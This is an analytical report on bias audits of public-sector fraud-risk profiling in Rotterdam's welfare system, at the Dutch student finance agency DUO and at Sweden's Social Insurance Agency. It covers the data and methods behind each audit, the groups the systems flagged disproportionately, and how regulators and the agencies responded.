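Of language, gender and parenthood, language produced the largest gap. The journalists made two copies of the data, one giving everyone weak Dutch and the other strong Dutch, and the model flagged 2.22 times as many people in the weak-Dutch copy. Welfare recipients must reach a certain level of Dutch or risk losing benefits. Among the real people in the data, those who had not met this requirement were almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had. With everything else held constant, they were still more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged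 as people who had met it 720 days earlier, so much of the gap came from the language inputs themselves.

Rotterdam's model had no input for ethnicity or place of birth, but language could partly stand in for origin. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits, and people with a Western migration background 9%. The journalists asked for Rotterdam's figures, but the city refused to provide them. Language was also an uneven proxy. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented among the high scores. About half the records had the code 0 for language, and people with that code were overrepresented among the high scores. The city could not explain what the code meant, so it is difficult to see how it could have justified using it to score people.

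Gender had a smaller effect, and a simple comparison of men and women partly hid it. Real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men on average. When the journalists changed only gender, the difference grew to almost 0.02, because other differences between the groups had been lowering women's scores relative to men's. Men appeared among the high scores at 0.90 times the expected rate of one in ten and women at 1.13 times, which made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. On the artificial records, the simple comparison showed men slightly ahead, although being a woman still raised the score when everything else was equal. A reviewer who compared only the two groups' overall rates could have concluded that gender did not matter.

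For parents the pattern was reversed. They were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7, but changing the data so that everyone had one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Parents were still overrepresented, though, and a parent faces the same investigation whichever input raised the score.

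People in financial trouble were also overrepresented by a factor of 1.7, and were more than twice as likely as people without such trouble to be flagged. These figures come from comparing real groups, so they may partly reflect other characteristics of these people.

The journalists then combined traits into profiles. One was a mother with two children and money problems, who was almost three times as likely as a man with the opposite characteristics to be flagged. Another was an Arabic-speaking man with weak Dutch who shared a home in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents are of migrant background. Merging the two profiles produced a migrant mother who was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. When the journalists gave every record her characteristics, more than 26% crossed the high-risk line.

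The figure of five is the distance between two profiles near opposite ends of the range. The journalists interviewed welfare recipients to choose realistic profiles, but they also picked traits they already knew would raise the score. The average migrant mother in Rotterdam may have been closer to the average Dutch man than these two profiles were to each other.

WIRED showed how traits combined to raise a person's rank on the city's list. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, and people above 27,000 risked investigation. A woman with otherwise identical traits ranked 4,542 places higher. Having two children added 2,134 places, and being newly single after a long relationship added another 3,267, which brought her to 26,758. Trouble paying bills added 1,959 and put her over the threshold. These ranks are estimates, because the city released only the average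 and spread of its real scores, so the journalists had to simulate the list. Still, the example shows why reviewing one input at a time can miss a problem, since no single change was large enough by itself to lead to an investigation.

### Fifty-two young people

Age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest. Yet only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27. This age group made up almost 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880 people under 27.

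A decision tree gives each person a value based on the past cases on the same branch. If only a handful of young people reached a branch, a few unusual cases could set the value for everyone like them. How officials chose those 52 people also matters. The city's themed campaigns could cover whole categories, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. But if most of the 52 were chosen because someone had reported a suspicion about them, the data would make young people in general look more likely to have incorrect claims. The city declined to explain in detail how it selected people for the training data.

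WIRED concludes that the sample was too small to be of any use. That is fair for people under 27, but it is not a reason to dismiss age altogether. Scores fell steadily as the journalists raised everyone's age in ten-year steps, and there must have been far more records for people in middle age. Early in the project, the city's team built a version of the model using only year of birth, sex and country of birth, and found that it did no better than choosing people at random. Age may have become useful later in combination with other inputs, or because the team trained later versions on different records. Either way, its rise to the top of the list was worth investigating.

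### What the missing outcomes leave open

The journalists received the training records without labels, so they could not see which investigations had found an incorrect claim. They asked the city for outcomes by group, and the city refused. Their results therefore show that the model selected people from different groups at different rates, but not whether it was wrong about some groups more often than others.

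The published ratios are not enough to determine whether the ratio of 1.25 for women reflects a difference of the same size in how often their claims were incorrect. If there was no such difference, the extra investigations would have fallen mainly on women who had done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam was in a much better position than the journalists to compare error rates between groups. Besides using the model and investigating particular categories of people, it had continued to check some recipients at random. The results of those random checks would not depend on earlier suspicions, so the city could have used them for the comparison if the sample was large enough. The journalists did not know which of the training records came from random checks. They did know that the records were unrepresentative, because about half had an irregularity, compared with 21% in a random sample.

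For gender, though, the copied dataset showed that the model gave different scores to two records that were identical except that one belonged to a woman. Outcomes could not overturn that finding. The Dutch data protection regulator had reasoned similarly about the childcare benefits model when it relied on a scorecard that gave foreigners extra points. Outcomes would still matter if the city tried to justify scoring men and women differently.

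The size of the gaps is less certain than their existence. The journalists tested the version from 2020 and 2021, and the city retrained the model every year, although 70% of the inputs were the same as in 2017 and 2018. People in the training data also tended to score higher than the city's recipients in general, so the journalists had to set the high-risk cut-off higher than the real one. At their estimate of the real cut-off, nearly half the records in the migrant-mother test would have counted as high-risk, instead of 26%. The comparisons between groups were substantively similar at other cut-offs.

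### The auditors and the unused script

The city's internal auditors, Concern Auditing, had examined the model at the city's request before any outsider did. Their conclusion appears in a parliamentary exchange between two MPs and a state secretary (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). According to the city, the auditors found that the developers had thought carefully about how to prevent bias. Knops gave three examples of this: the inputs included no protected characteristics such as nationality, the data contained no direct identifiers, and staff screened the results to avoid unnecessary repeat investigations.

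None of these measures dealt with the gaps that the journalists later found. The model did not use nationality, but it did use gender and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects. Removing names protects privacy but does not change anyone's score. Screening out unnecessary investigations may spare some individuals, but staff would have to compare groups to notice that the model was selecting one too often.

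The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), the city's independent spending watchdog, was much more critical. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warned that the fraud model could produce biased outcomes, for instance by using low literacy as a proxy, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The auditors could not trace how the developers had made their ethical choices. Residents who were called in had no way to understand what part the model had played. Nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms, and the city had no complete list of them.

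The auditors found no comparison between the model and older ways of selecting people. The 2017 pilot had partly made this comparison, but the project team admitted that the numbers were too small to confirm that the model was better. The Court of Audit made six recommendations, and the city accepted all of them but did not stop using the model immediately.

A trade union and a civil rights group urged the city council to halt Rotterdam's own profiling of welfare recipients (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). They pointed out that the mayor had halted a SyRI project in 2019 because he doubted that it was lawful. The city had defended its model partly on the grounds that it spared other recipients from checks. The two groups replied that lighter treatment for everyone else could not make up for biased treatment of one group. The minister's answer in Leijten and Bruins Slot (2022), *Vragen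 gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, shows that the city repeated its defence even after the Court of Audit's report.

All this time, the model's source code contained a script that tested whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among the top tenth of scores. The handbook for data scientists did not mention it, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. Running it would have shown the city how heavily the model weighed against young people. It might have shown only a small gap for women, because it compared groups without holding other characteristics constant. It did not cover language, so it could have missed the gap of 2.22.

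The city did not use the script, but Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, told WIRED that staff had run similar tests and found some groups overrepresented among the highest scores. The city also said it had changed the selection of inputs four times before it gave up on the model. According to WIRED, the city knew from its own assessment which groups the model flagged more often, and it removed some proxies but kept using the model until the suspension. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for work and income, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm.

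Staff may have run the tests only after Moti spoke. Or they may have already found the differences, and Moti either did not know or considered them justified and so did not call them bias. The published accounts do not give the tests' results or identify every group tested. They also do not date the tests, so it is impossible to tell how long the city kept using the model after it first found the differences.

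The changes were partial. Van Schie and colleagues reproduce part of a list that Moti published in August 2021. The city had removed gender, several language inputs, and physical and psychological obstacles to work. It had kept age, the number of children and the age at which a mother first gave birth. That last input applied to mothers, so it could still have helped to distinguish women from men. De Rotte acknowledged that some proxies for ethnicity also remained.

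Accounts also differ on when and why Rotterdam stopped using the model. Lighthouse Reports says the city suspended it in mid-2021, and that the city explained it had found bias in its own assessments and could not eliminate it. WIRED says the suspension came in late 2021 and attributes it to a critical external review. Both reasons could have played a part. By 2023 the city had agreed with the journalists' general findings and acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was working on a replacement but would not describe it in detail.

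In 2022 the city still said that its developers looked critically at whether each input was discriminatory. The Court of Audit had found that they needed to keep better records of those checks. The city conceded in a later evaluation of how it governed algorithms that its staff had done a great deal but written little of it down.

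## Dutch student grants: bias found by linking records the agency did not hold

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a far simpler profile than Rotterdam's, with only three characteristics. None of them concerned origin, and all three had been public in letters to parliament since 2012. Yet students with a non-European migration background received home visits at several times the rate of students of Dutch origin. DUO had no records of students' origins, so nobody could measure the difference properly until 2024, when the national statistics office matched DUO's files with its own.

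### A score made by hand

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, worth about €200 more a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some claim it while still living at home. To find them, DUO scored everyone who received the larger grant, and officials used the scores to decide where to send inspectors. Between 2012 and 2023 inspectors visited almost 27,000 students, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud.

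DUO commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 came from a table that combined the student's age with the distance to the parents' address, and was generally higher for students who were young or lived close to their parents. R3 was an adjustment based on age and how long the student had lived away from home. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. If R2 and R3 added up to 60, a university student would score 48, an average risk, while a student at the lowest vocational levels would score 72, a high risk.

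Officials and investigators chose the criteria around 2010, in a pilot and workshops, drawing on experience and what they called common sense. They set the weights using records of 934 students. Nobody documented how they picked those students, so selective labels may have distorted the weights. Some formulas are also missing from the surviving spreadsheet.

Two of the three criteria, education level and distance from parents, are closely related to origin. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was 42.1% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age, the third criterion, partly offset the effect of the other two, because the profile gave older students fewer points and students over 25 more often had a non-European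 background.

### Matching the files

After the childcare benefits scandal, in 2018 or 2019 (the audit report gives both years), DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. The check could not have found direct discrimination by migration background, because the profile did not use it as an input. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had considered indirect discrimination, or that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, lawyers or the press had warned DUO about the criteria. But according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*, two lawyers and a student had reported suspicions of ethnic profiling. DUO had earlier claimed that it had received no such warnings.

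In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. Of the 376 students, 367 had a migration background. But these were all students who had gone to a lawyer, and they might differ from those DUO visited. The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the Dutch Ministry of Education, had no data on students' origins either. The ministry told parliament that PwC had instead used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. Algorithm Audit rejected this approach because students may differ considerably from their neighbours. Its first report, in February 2024, therefore left the question of bias open.

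Statistics Netherlands held the records of students' origins that DUO lacked. At DUO's request, it linked them to DUO's records of scores, visits and outcomes. It returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit asked for figures on 1,401 groups, such as high-risk students selected for a visit. It could then compare students by origin without either it or DUO needing to know any individual student's origin. Britain's DWP decided not to attempt this kind of comparison where it lacked data.

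This method cannot detect bias against the grandchildren of migrants, because Statistics Netherlands counts students whose parents were both born in the Netherlands as Dutch. An auditor who has only totals also cannot hold a student's full living situation constant, which the journalists in Rotterdam could do with individual records. Outsiders cannot link the records unless the agency supplies its files. But the method covered every recipient on the chosen dates and did not require guessing origin from surnames.

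### The score and the officials

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows everyone who received the larger grant on 1 February 2014 through each stage. Students are counted as non-European if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The last column compares how likely non-European students and students of Dutch origin were to reach each stage.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Non-European share | Relative chance |
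|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Visited, with a known outcome | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | – |

The profile classed about 28% of non-European students as high risk, and about 14% of students of Dutch origin. Officials then went through each region's list, broadly from the highest score down, and chose whom to visit. Among students classed as high risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select a non-European student as one of Dutch origin, compared with 1.8 times among those classed as lower risk.

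A rough calculation from these figures separates the effect of the score from the effect of officials' choices. If officials had visited about 5.6% of high-risk students and 0.4% of the others, regardless of origin, the score alone would have led them to select non-European students about 1.7 times as often as students of Dutch origin. They actually selected them 6.2 times as often. The score may account for somewhat more than this calculation suggests, since officials started with the highest scores. But even in the top class, with scores of 80 and above, only 43.5% of students were non-European, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students whom officials selected.

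At DUO, most of the disparity arose when people made the selection, although agencies present human judgement as a safeguard. The officials' instructions may explain part of it. DUO told them to skip student houses, where checks in 2013 had found little misuse and raised practical and legal problems. It told them to look for students registered close to their parents, in crowded homes or with families that had young children. Living with relatives also counted as a reason to visit, although a student who lives with a brother or an aunt is entitled to the larger grant. Such rules could easily lead officials towards migrant families without mentioning origin. The lists also showed students' names. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but this is weak reassurance because it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this stage.

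The instructions also counted distance a second time. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit calls this an overreaction by officials. That may be right, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because visiting mainly the highest-scoring students will turn a moderate difference in average scores into a large difference in visits.

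A reviewer who tested only the 2019 risk scores, with every student included, would have found no bias against non-European students. By then the larger grant went mostly to vocational students, and the profile was slightly less likely to class non-European students as high risk, with a ratio of 0.9. This was because many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO did not know, and the profile gave these students a score of zero. Among students with an actual score, about 48% of non-European students were classed as high risk, against 34% of everyone else. Officials still selected non-European students 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

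### Were the extra visits justified?

In 2014, inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to non-European students and about 17% of visits to everyone else. DUO could have cited this difference in precision as evidence that its visits to non-European students were much better targeted. But non-European students were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing (the false positive share), because DUO visited them at a much higher rate.

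Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against non-European students mainly to excessive checking. Extra visits explain much of the number, but not why each visit was more likely to end in a finding. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The audit could not examine the visits. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, which is some evidence against harsher judgement, though only for students who objected. Students won one in four of the court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, so a finding of misuse was far from certain to be correct.

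Random checks avoid part of this problem. DUO and government auditors had drawn control samples in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much money the agency was losing. Algorithm Audit reused these samples to test the profile. In 2014, 14 of 387 students (3.6%) were receiving the grant wrongly. In 2017, when the sample covered only vocational students, 11 of 293 were (3.8%).

The 2014 sample gives the profile some support. Of the 49 students the profile classed as high risk, 7 were misusing the grant, compared with 7 of the other 338. But in 2017 the pattern was reversed, with 2 of 111 high-risk students misusing the grant and 9 of the other 182. That difference was small enough to be chance, but the result means DUO had no good evidence that the score worked for vocational students, the main group receiving the grant from 2015 until the profile's suspension in 2023. DUO considered changing the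 profile when the rules changed in 2015 but left it as it was.

The separate criteria did no better. Higher vocational students misused the grant significantly more often than university students in 2014, but no other difference between types of education was significant in either year. The profile treated younger students as a higher risk, but none of the 24 youngest was misusing the grant in 2014. Distance had the strongest support that year, when 5 of the 21 students living within a kilometre of their parents were misusing the grant, compared with none of the 137 living more than 50 kilometres away. But in 2017 inspectors found no misuse among the 52 students living within two kilometres. At the average rate, a group of that size would show no misuse about one time in seven, so this does not prove that distance was useless.

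The random samples were also too small to show whether misuse differed by origin. This was avoidable, because around 2,500 random checks would probably have been enough to detect a doubling of the misuse rate from 3% to 6%, and DUO selected almost 3,200 students for visits in 2014 alone.

DUO did measure the success of the whole process, which combined the risk score with officials' choices. In 2014, its visits found misuse in 38.9% of selected cases, more than ten times the rate in the random sample, and the audit report concludes from this that risk profiling was effective. But the high-risk class on its own had a lift of about 4 in the 2014 sample and 0.5 in the 2017 one.

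### Looking for bias without origin data

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, written partly by Algorithm Audit's researchers, tests a method for agencies that will never get linked data. A clustering algorithm sorts students into groups with similar characteristics by repeatedly splitting the group in which high-risk classifications vary most. The researchers built the groups on 80% of the data and tested the differences between them on the remaining 20%, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias.

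The analysis divided the 214,599 students with a known risk class in 2014 into three groups. The profile classed 3% of students in the first group as high risk, 19% in the second and 50% in the third. Students in the third group were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers used the figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 41% of this group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two.

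The match is encouraging but easy to overrate. The algorithm sorted students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to score them, so it was likely to find that vocational students living near their parents scored high, which was already clear from the formula. Recognising that these students were disproportionately of migrant background was harder and required the origin data. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. They also ran it on the scores rather than on the officials' selections, where the larger disparity arose.

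### The apology and what followed

Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister, suspended the profile in 2023, and DUO was to choose students at random instead. He relied on PwC's study, which used neighbourhood figures, when he apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. The origin data arrived two months later, and officials wrote in the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) that the bias now looked even stronger than PwC's study had suggested.

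The Data Protection Authority, which had earlier ruled against the childcare benefits model, also found indirect discrimination. According to Computable, the authority concluded that DUO had used the algorithm unlawfully, because the criteria had no objective justification. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the government cited Algorithm Audit's results and accepted that type of education was not a justified criterion. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and calls the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination.

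The government announced a €61 million compensation plan in 2024, which would be about €6,000 each if divided evenly among the almost 10,000 students accused. It would be much harder to compensate only the students whom DUO visited because of the bias, since officials followed no fixed procedure that anyone could rerun without the biased steps.

A state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and check people at random, or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but at the 2014 rate of misuse, finding the same 1,240 cases would have taken around 34,000 visits, more than DUO made from 2012 to 2023. The commission argues that if the government wants to use profiling again, it should first show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and test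 it for discriminatory effects. DUO is working on a new system to detect misuse of the grant.

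## Sweden: an inspectorate overruled and an internal test that was hard to fail

DUO could not measure how its profile treated migrants until the Dutch statistics office linked the records in 2024. In Sweden, an official inspectorate had compared groups by 2018, when it told the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) that a model for scoring parents' benefit claims did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the inspectorate's method and used the model for another seven years. It also wrote its own fairness procedure, which the model could have passed even if it selected women at almost three times the rate of men.

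### The benefit and the inspectorate's finding

Sweden pays temporary parental benefit to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Parents declare on their honour that the child is ill and that they are not working. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) cannot afford to check every parent, for example by visiting them at home, according to its report *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), so it checks a selection. Computer Weekly reports that the agency introduced a machine learning system to score applicants in 2013, and that a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. Applicants did not know that a model had selected them, and some waited longer for their money while investigators checked their claims.

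The Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises the agency, examined the model using records of claims investigated in 2017, some from a random control sample and the rest selected by the model. ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes found in the random sample with its share of the mistakes found through the model. If women accounted for half of the mistakes in the random sample, for instance, they should also account for about half of those found through the model. ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", as quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

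The agency publicly replied that it was unclear whether ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". This objection had some merit. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness that can conflict. ISF's measure is also demanding for a model that selects very few people. Using the model, the agency investigated only about one applicant in 190, all from the top of the ranking. Small differences in average risk between groups can grow there, as at DUO, so even an accurate model might fail the test.

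But that would have been a reason to investigate the differences further. It is also a weak defence where the groups make mistakes equally often, as men and women did in the random checks.

Others besides ISF raised concerns. In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee called the agency's practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to privacy. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, in a note that journalists later obtained in redacted form.

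### The same data from a different office

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked the agency about its models in October 2021, and it refused to answer. Over the next three years they sent dozens of freedom of information requests and went to court twice, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). As a test, they asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

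The agency argued that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. It also cited its estimate of widespread fraud, although the checks behind that estimate had not established intent. The risk of evasion is a fair reason to keep some of a model's inputs secret, but a poor one to hide how often the model wrongly selects women, because a parent cannot use that figure to evade a check. The journalists asked the agency how anyone could use it that way, and the agency declined to explain.

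They then asked ISF for the data behind its 2018 report, and ISF released it, although the agency had refused to release the same data. The data covered 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017 and recorded whether each investigation found a mistake. The agency had selected 1,047 of them at random and the other 5,082 with the model. About 977,730 people applied for the benefit that year.

The journalists had outcome data, which they had never obtained in Rotterdam, but they did not have the model, its code or a list of its inputs, so they could not alter one fact about a person and see how the score changed. They also received the data in five separate versions, each showing a single characteristic, such as sex or income, and could not match a person across versions. They therefore could not tell how the model treated migrant women, or how much of the gap between men and women came from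 differences in income.

### What the 2017 figures show

The journalists used the control sample to estimate how many applicants belonged to each group. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, for example, which implies about 429,600 male applicants. The journalists assumed that the model had scored every applicant, and calculated how often it selected people from each group. They then resampled the data 10,000 times to check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance.

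Each value in the table is the first group's figure divided by the second group's. A value below 1 means the first group's figure was lower.

| Groups compared | Referral rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
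| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

People count as having a foreign background if they were born abroad or if both their parents were.

The absolute risk of being selected was small for everyone. By a rough calculation from these figures, the model selected about four in every thousand men who applied and six in every thousand women. But the evidence of unequal treatment is strongest for women, because every measure in the table was worse for them. The model selected them more often, wrongly selected a larger share of those who had made no mistake, and was right less often about those it selected. Lighthouse Reports also found that women in the control sample did not make more mistakes than men.

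That last finding rests on only about 460 men and 587 women. If roughly a fifth of claims contain a mistake, as the agency found in its random checks, a sample this size could miss a difference of up to about five percentage points. But the model's selection would be justified only if women made mistakes about one and a half times as often as men, at rates of perhaps 24% and 16%, and the sample would probably have revealed a gap that wide.

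An older experiment found a similar pattern. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) reports that in a randomised study in spring 2006, 19% of women's use of the benefit was excessive, compared with 28% of men's. The study measured how much of the benefit people used wrongly, not how many claims contained a mistake, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, it gave the agency reason to be suspicious of a model that mostly selected women.

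### Higher precision for people of foreign background

The results for people of foreign background are easier to dispute. Investigators found mistakes 1.2 times as often when the model selected someone of foreign background as when it selected someone of Swedish background. The agency could use this to defend the model, because if the model had flagged people of foreign background on weaker grounds than others, investigators should have found mistakes less often among them, as they did among women.

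A critic could point to the false positive rate instead. Among people who had made no mistake, those of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation. Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups are the same size and make mistakes equally often. The model selects 100 people from the first group, 25 of whom had made a mistake, and 250 from the second, 75 of whom had. Precision is 25% for the first group and 30% for the second, so the model looks more accurate for the second group. Yet 175 people in that group are investigated despite having made no mistake, compared with 75 in the first.

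People of foreign background made up a larger share of those the model selected than of those in the control sample who had made mistakes. They may have made mistakes more often than other applicants, but not two and a half times as often.

As at DUO, stricter investigators might also partly explain the higher precision. The journalists could not test this because they did not have the case files.

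### The agency's fairness procedure

After ISF's report, the agency designed a procedure for testing whether a model treated groups equally. The journalists obtained a document describing it. The agency confirmed in an interview that it used the procedure but would not say how often or release any results, so the journalists ran the 2017 data through it themselves.

The first step compares a group's share of the control sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency makes no further checks for that group.

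This threshold permits a large imbalance. Men made up 43.94% of the control sample, so their share of the people selected could fall to just above 21.97% without counting as halved. Women would then make up about 78% of those selected, or roughly 3.6 women for every man. Part of that imbalance would arise because more women apply for the benefit. With that difference accounted for, the model could still select women at about 2.8 times the rate of men and pass.

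The limit also varies with the size of the group, for no obvious reason. By the same arithmetic, the model fails the test for a group that makes up 10% of applicants once it selects the group's members 2.25 times as often as everyone else. For a group that makes up 30%, the ratio can reach almost 3.5 before the model fails. The model passed for people of foreign background although it selected them almost 2.5 times as often as others. It would have failed if they had made up less than about a sixth of applicants, because the same ratio would then have doubled their share.

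Only education failed the first step, because the share of people with a university degree halved. Income passed, perhaps narrowly. If half of all applicants earned more than the median, the limit would have been 25%, and these applicants would have made up about 25.2% of the people selected.

The second step applies only to groups that fail the first. It compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the selected people found to have made a mistake, and the group fails if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points. The journalists applied this step to every group, including those that had passed the first, and all of them passed. Judging by the published ratios, women made up about 66% of the people selected and 64% of those found to have made a mistake, a difference of about 2 points.

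For small groups, the second step cannot detect excessive checking. Suppose a minority makes up 8% of the people selected and investigators find no mistakes in any of their claims. Its share of the mistakes is zero, only 8 percentage points below its share of the people selected. The group passes, even though every investigation of its members was unnecessary.

No result stops a model automatically. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department reviews the results and decides whether the agency can use the model anyway. The agency would not say how often this had happened.

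Lighthouse Reports objects that the procedure never requires the agency to justify a difference that passes the first step. The procedure also doesn't test combinations of characteristics, such as being both a woman and a migrant, which mattered a great deal in Rotterdam. A loose first test could be useful for catching extreme cases quickly if the agency then examined smaller differences more carefully, but the agency looked no further once the test was passed. It had criticised ISF for using a test that might not be accepted, and its own replacement was far easier to pass.

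The agency did not dispute the journalists' results or the design of their analysis. It argued that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. When the journalists asked why, in that case, it had created an equal treatment procedure, it replied only that this was "appropriate".

### Two regulators and no ruling

Sweden's Equality Ombudsman (DO) can investigate discrimination in social insurance. After the journalists published their findings in November 2024, DO invited people who felt the model had discriminated against them to file a complaint. Nobody did, and DO did not open a case, according to *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen).

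DO could have investigated on its own initiative. Its representatives told the auditors that such a case could not have won compensation for anyone or set a legal precedent, and might have taken more resources. DO could at most have issued criticism, which the agency was free to ignore. These limits were real, but the lack of complaints was poor evidence that no one had been harmed. The auditors note that people find it hard to know why an agency is checking their claim, and the agency had not told applicants that it used a model.

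The data protection authority, IMY, had stronger powers and could have issued a reprimand, ordered changes or imposed a fine. It opened a case in June 2025 after reading the Lighthouse Reports article. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked the agency what personal data it currently used to select parents for checks, whether it used AI and whether it had assessed the risks to data protection. IMY planned to ask more specific questions about legality later.

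The agency replied on 5 September that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to use it again. IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the data processing had been lawful. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped, so there was no need to investigate further.

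An IMY lawyer, Måns Lysén, said that any risks with the system had ceased. That was true for future applicants, but parents the agency had already investigated did not find out whether it had used their data lawfully. The Dutch data protection authority, by contrast, ruled on the childcare benefits model and imposed a fine even though the tax authority had already dropped the nationality indicator. If a regulator closes its case whenever an agency withdraws a model, the agency can avoid a ruling by withdrawing the model before the regulator rules.

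Nothing in these documents shows that the agency withdrew the model for that purpose. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It later told the National Audit Office that some of the model's indicators, which it did not identify, risked breaching prohibitions in the Act, but maintained that the selection had not been skewed in a way that broke Swedish discrimination law. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) says that the Act's ban on social scoring limits the information the agency can use in risk profiles. That ban may be the one the indicators risked breaching, though the agency does not make the connection itself.

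### Risk selection after the model

The agency stopped using one model but did not give up risk selection. It says it has worked with risk profiles for more than ten years and they are an integral part of its operations. For temporary parental benefit, it now also receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. A record that a parent was at work on a day they claimed for is direct evidence about that claim, whereas a risk score mostly shows that the parent resembles people whose claims were wrong. Employers' records still cannot show whether the child was ill.

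In October 2025, the agency introduced a risk profile for sickness benefit that, unlike the parental-benefit model, follows fixed rules. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) describes how the profile picks out people who may have worked while receiving the benefit. The agency asks the tax authority whether an employer reported paying them for the same period, compares any reported pay with the income on which their benefit is based, and reviews the cases that look most worth investigating. The agency notes that a match does not prove that a payment was wrong.

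Comparing claims with pay records makes the later stages of this check rely less on guesswork, but a rule-based profile still decides whose records the agency requests. DUO's profile was also a simple set of rules, and it discriminated. The government asked the agency to evaluate the sickness benefit profile and report by 2 November 2026. The agency planned to measure how many reviews did and did not find a wrong payment, how much money the checks recovered or saved, and what they cost. It did not plan to compare groups, so the evaluation could not detect the kind of difference that ISF found in 2018.

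The agency is also testing a profile aimed at deliberate wrong payments. The test follows an analysis suggesting that 8% of an undefined group account for 80% of such payments. The pilot combines risk scoring with network analysis. The agency reports that the pilot has led to larger repayment demands and more police reports than its ordinary checks, but gives no figures on who was selected.

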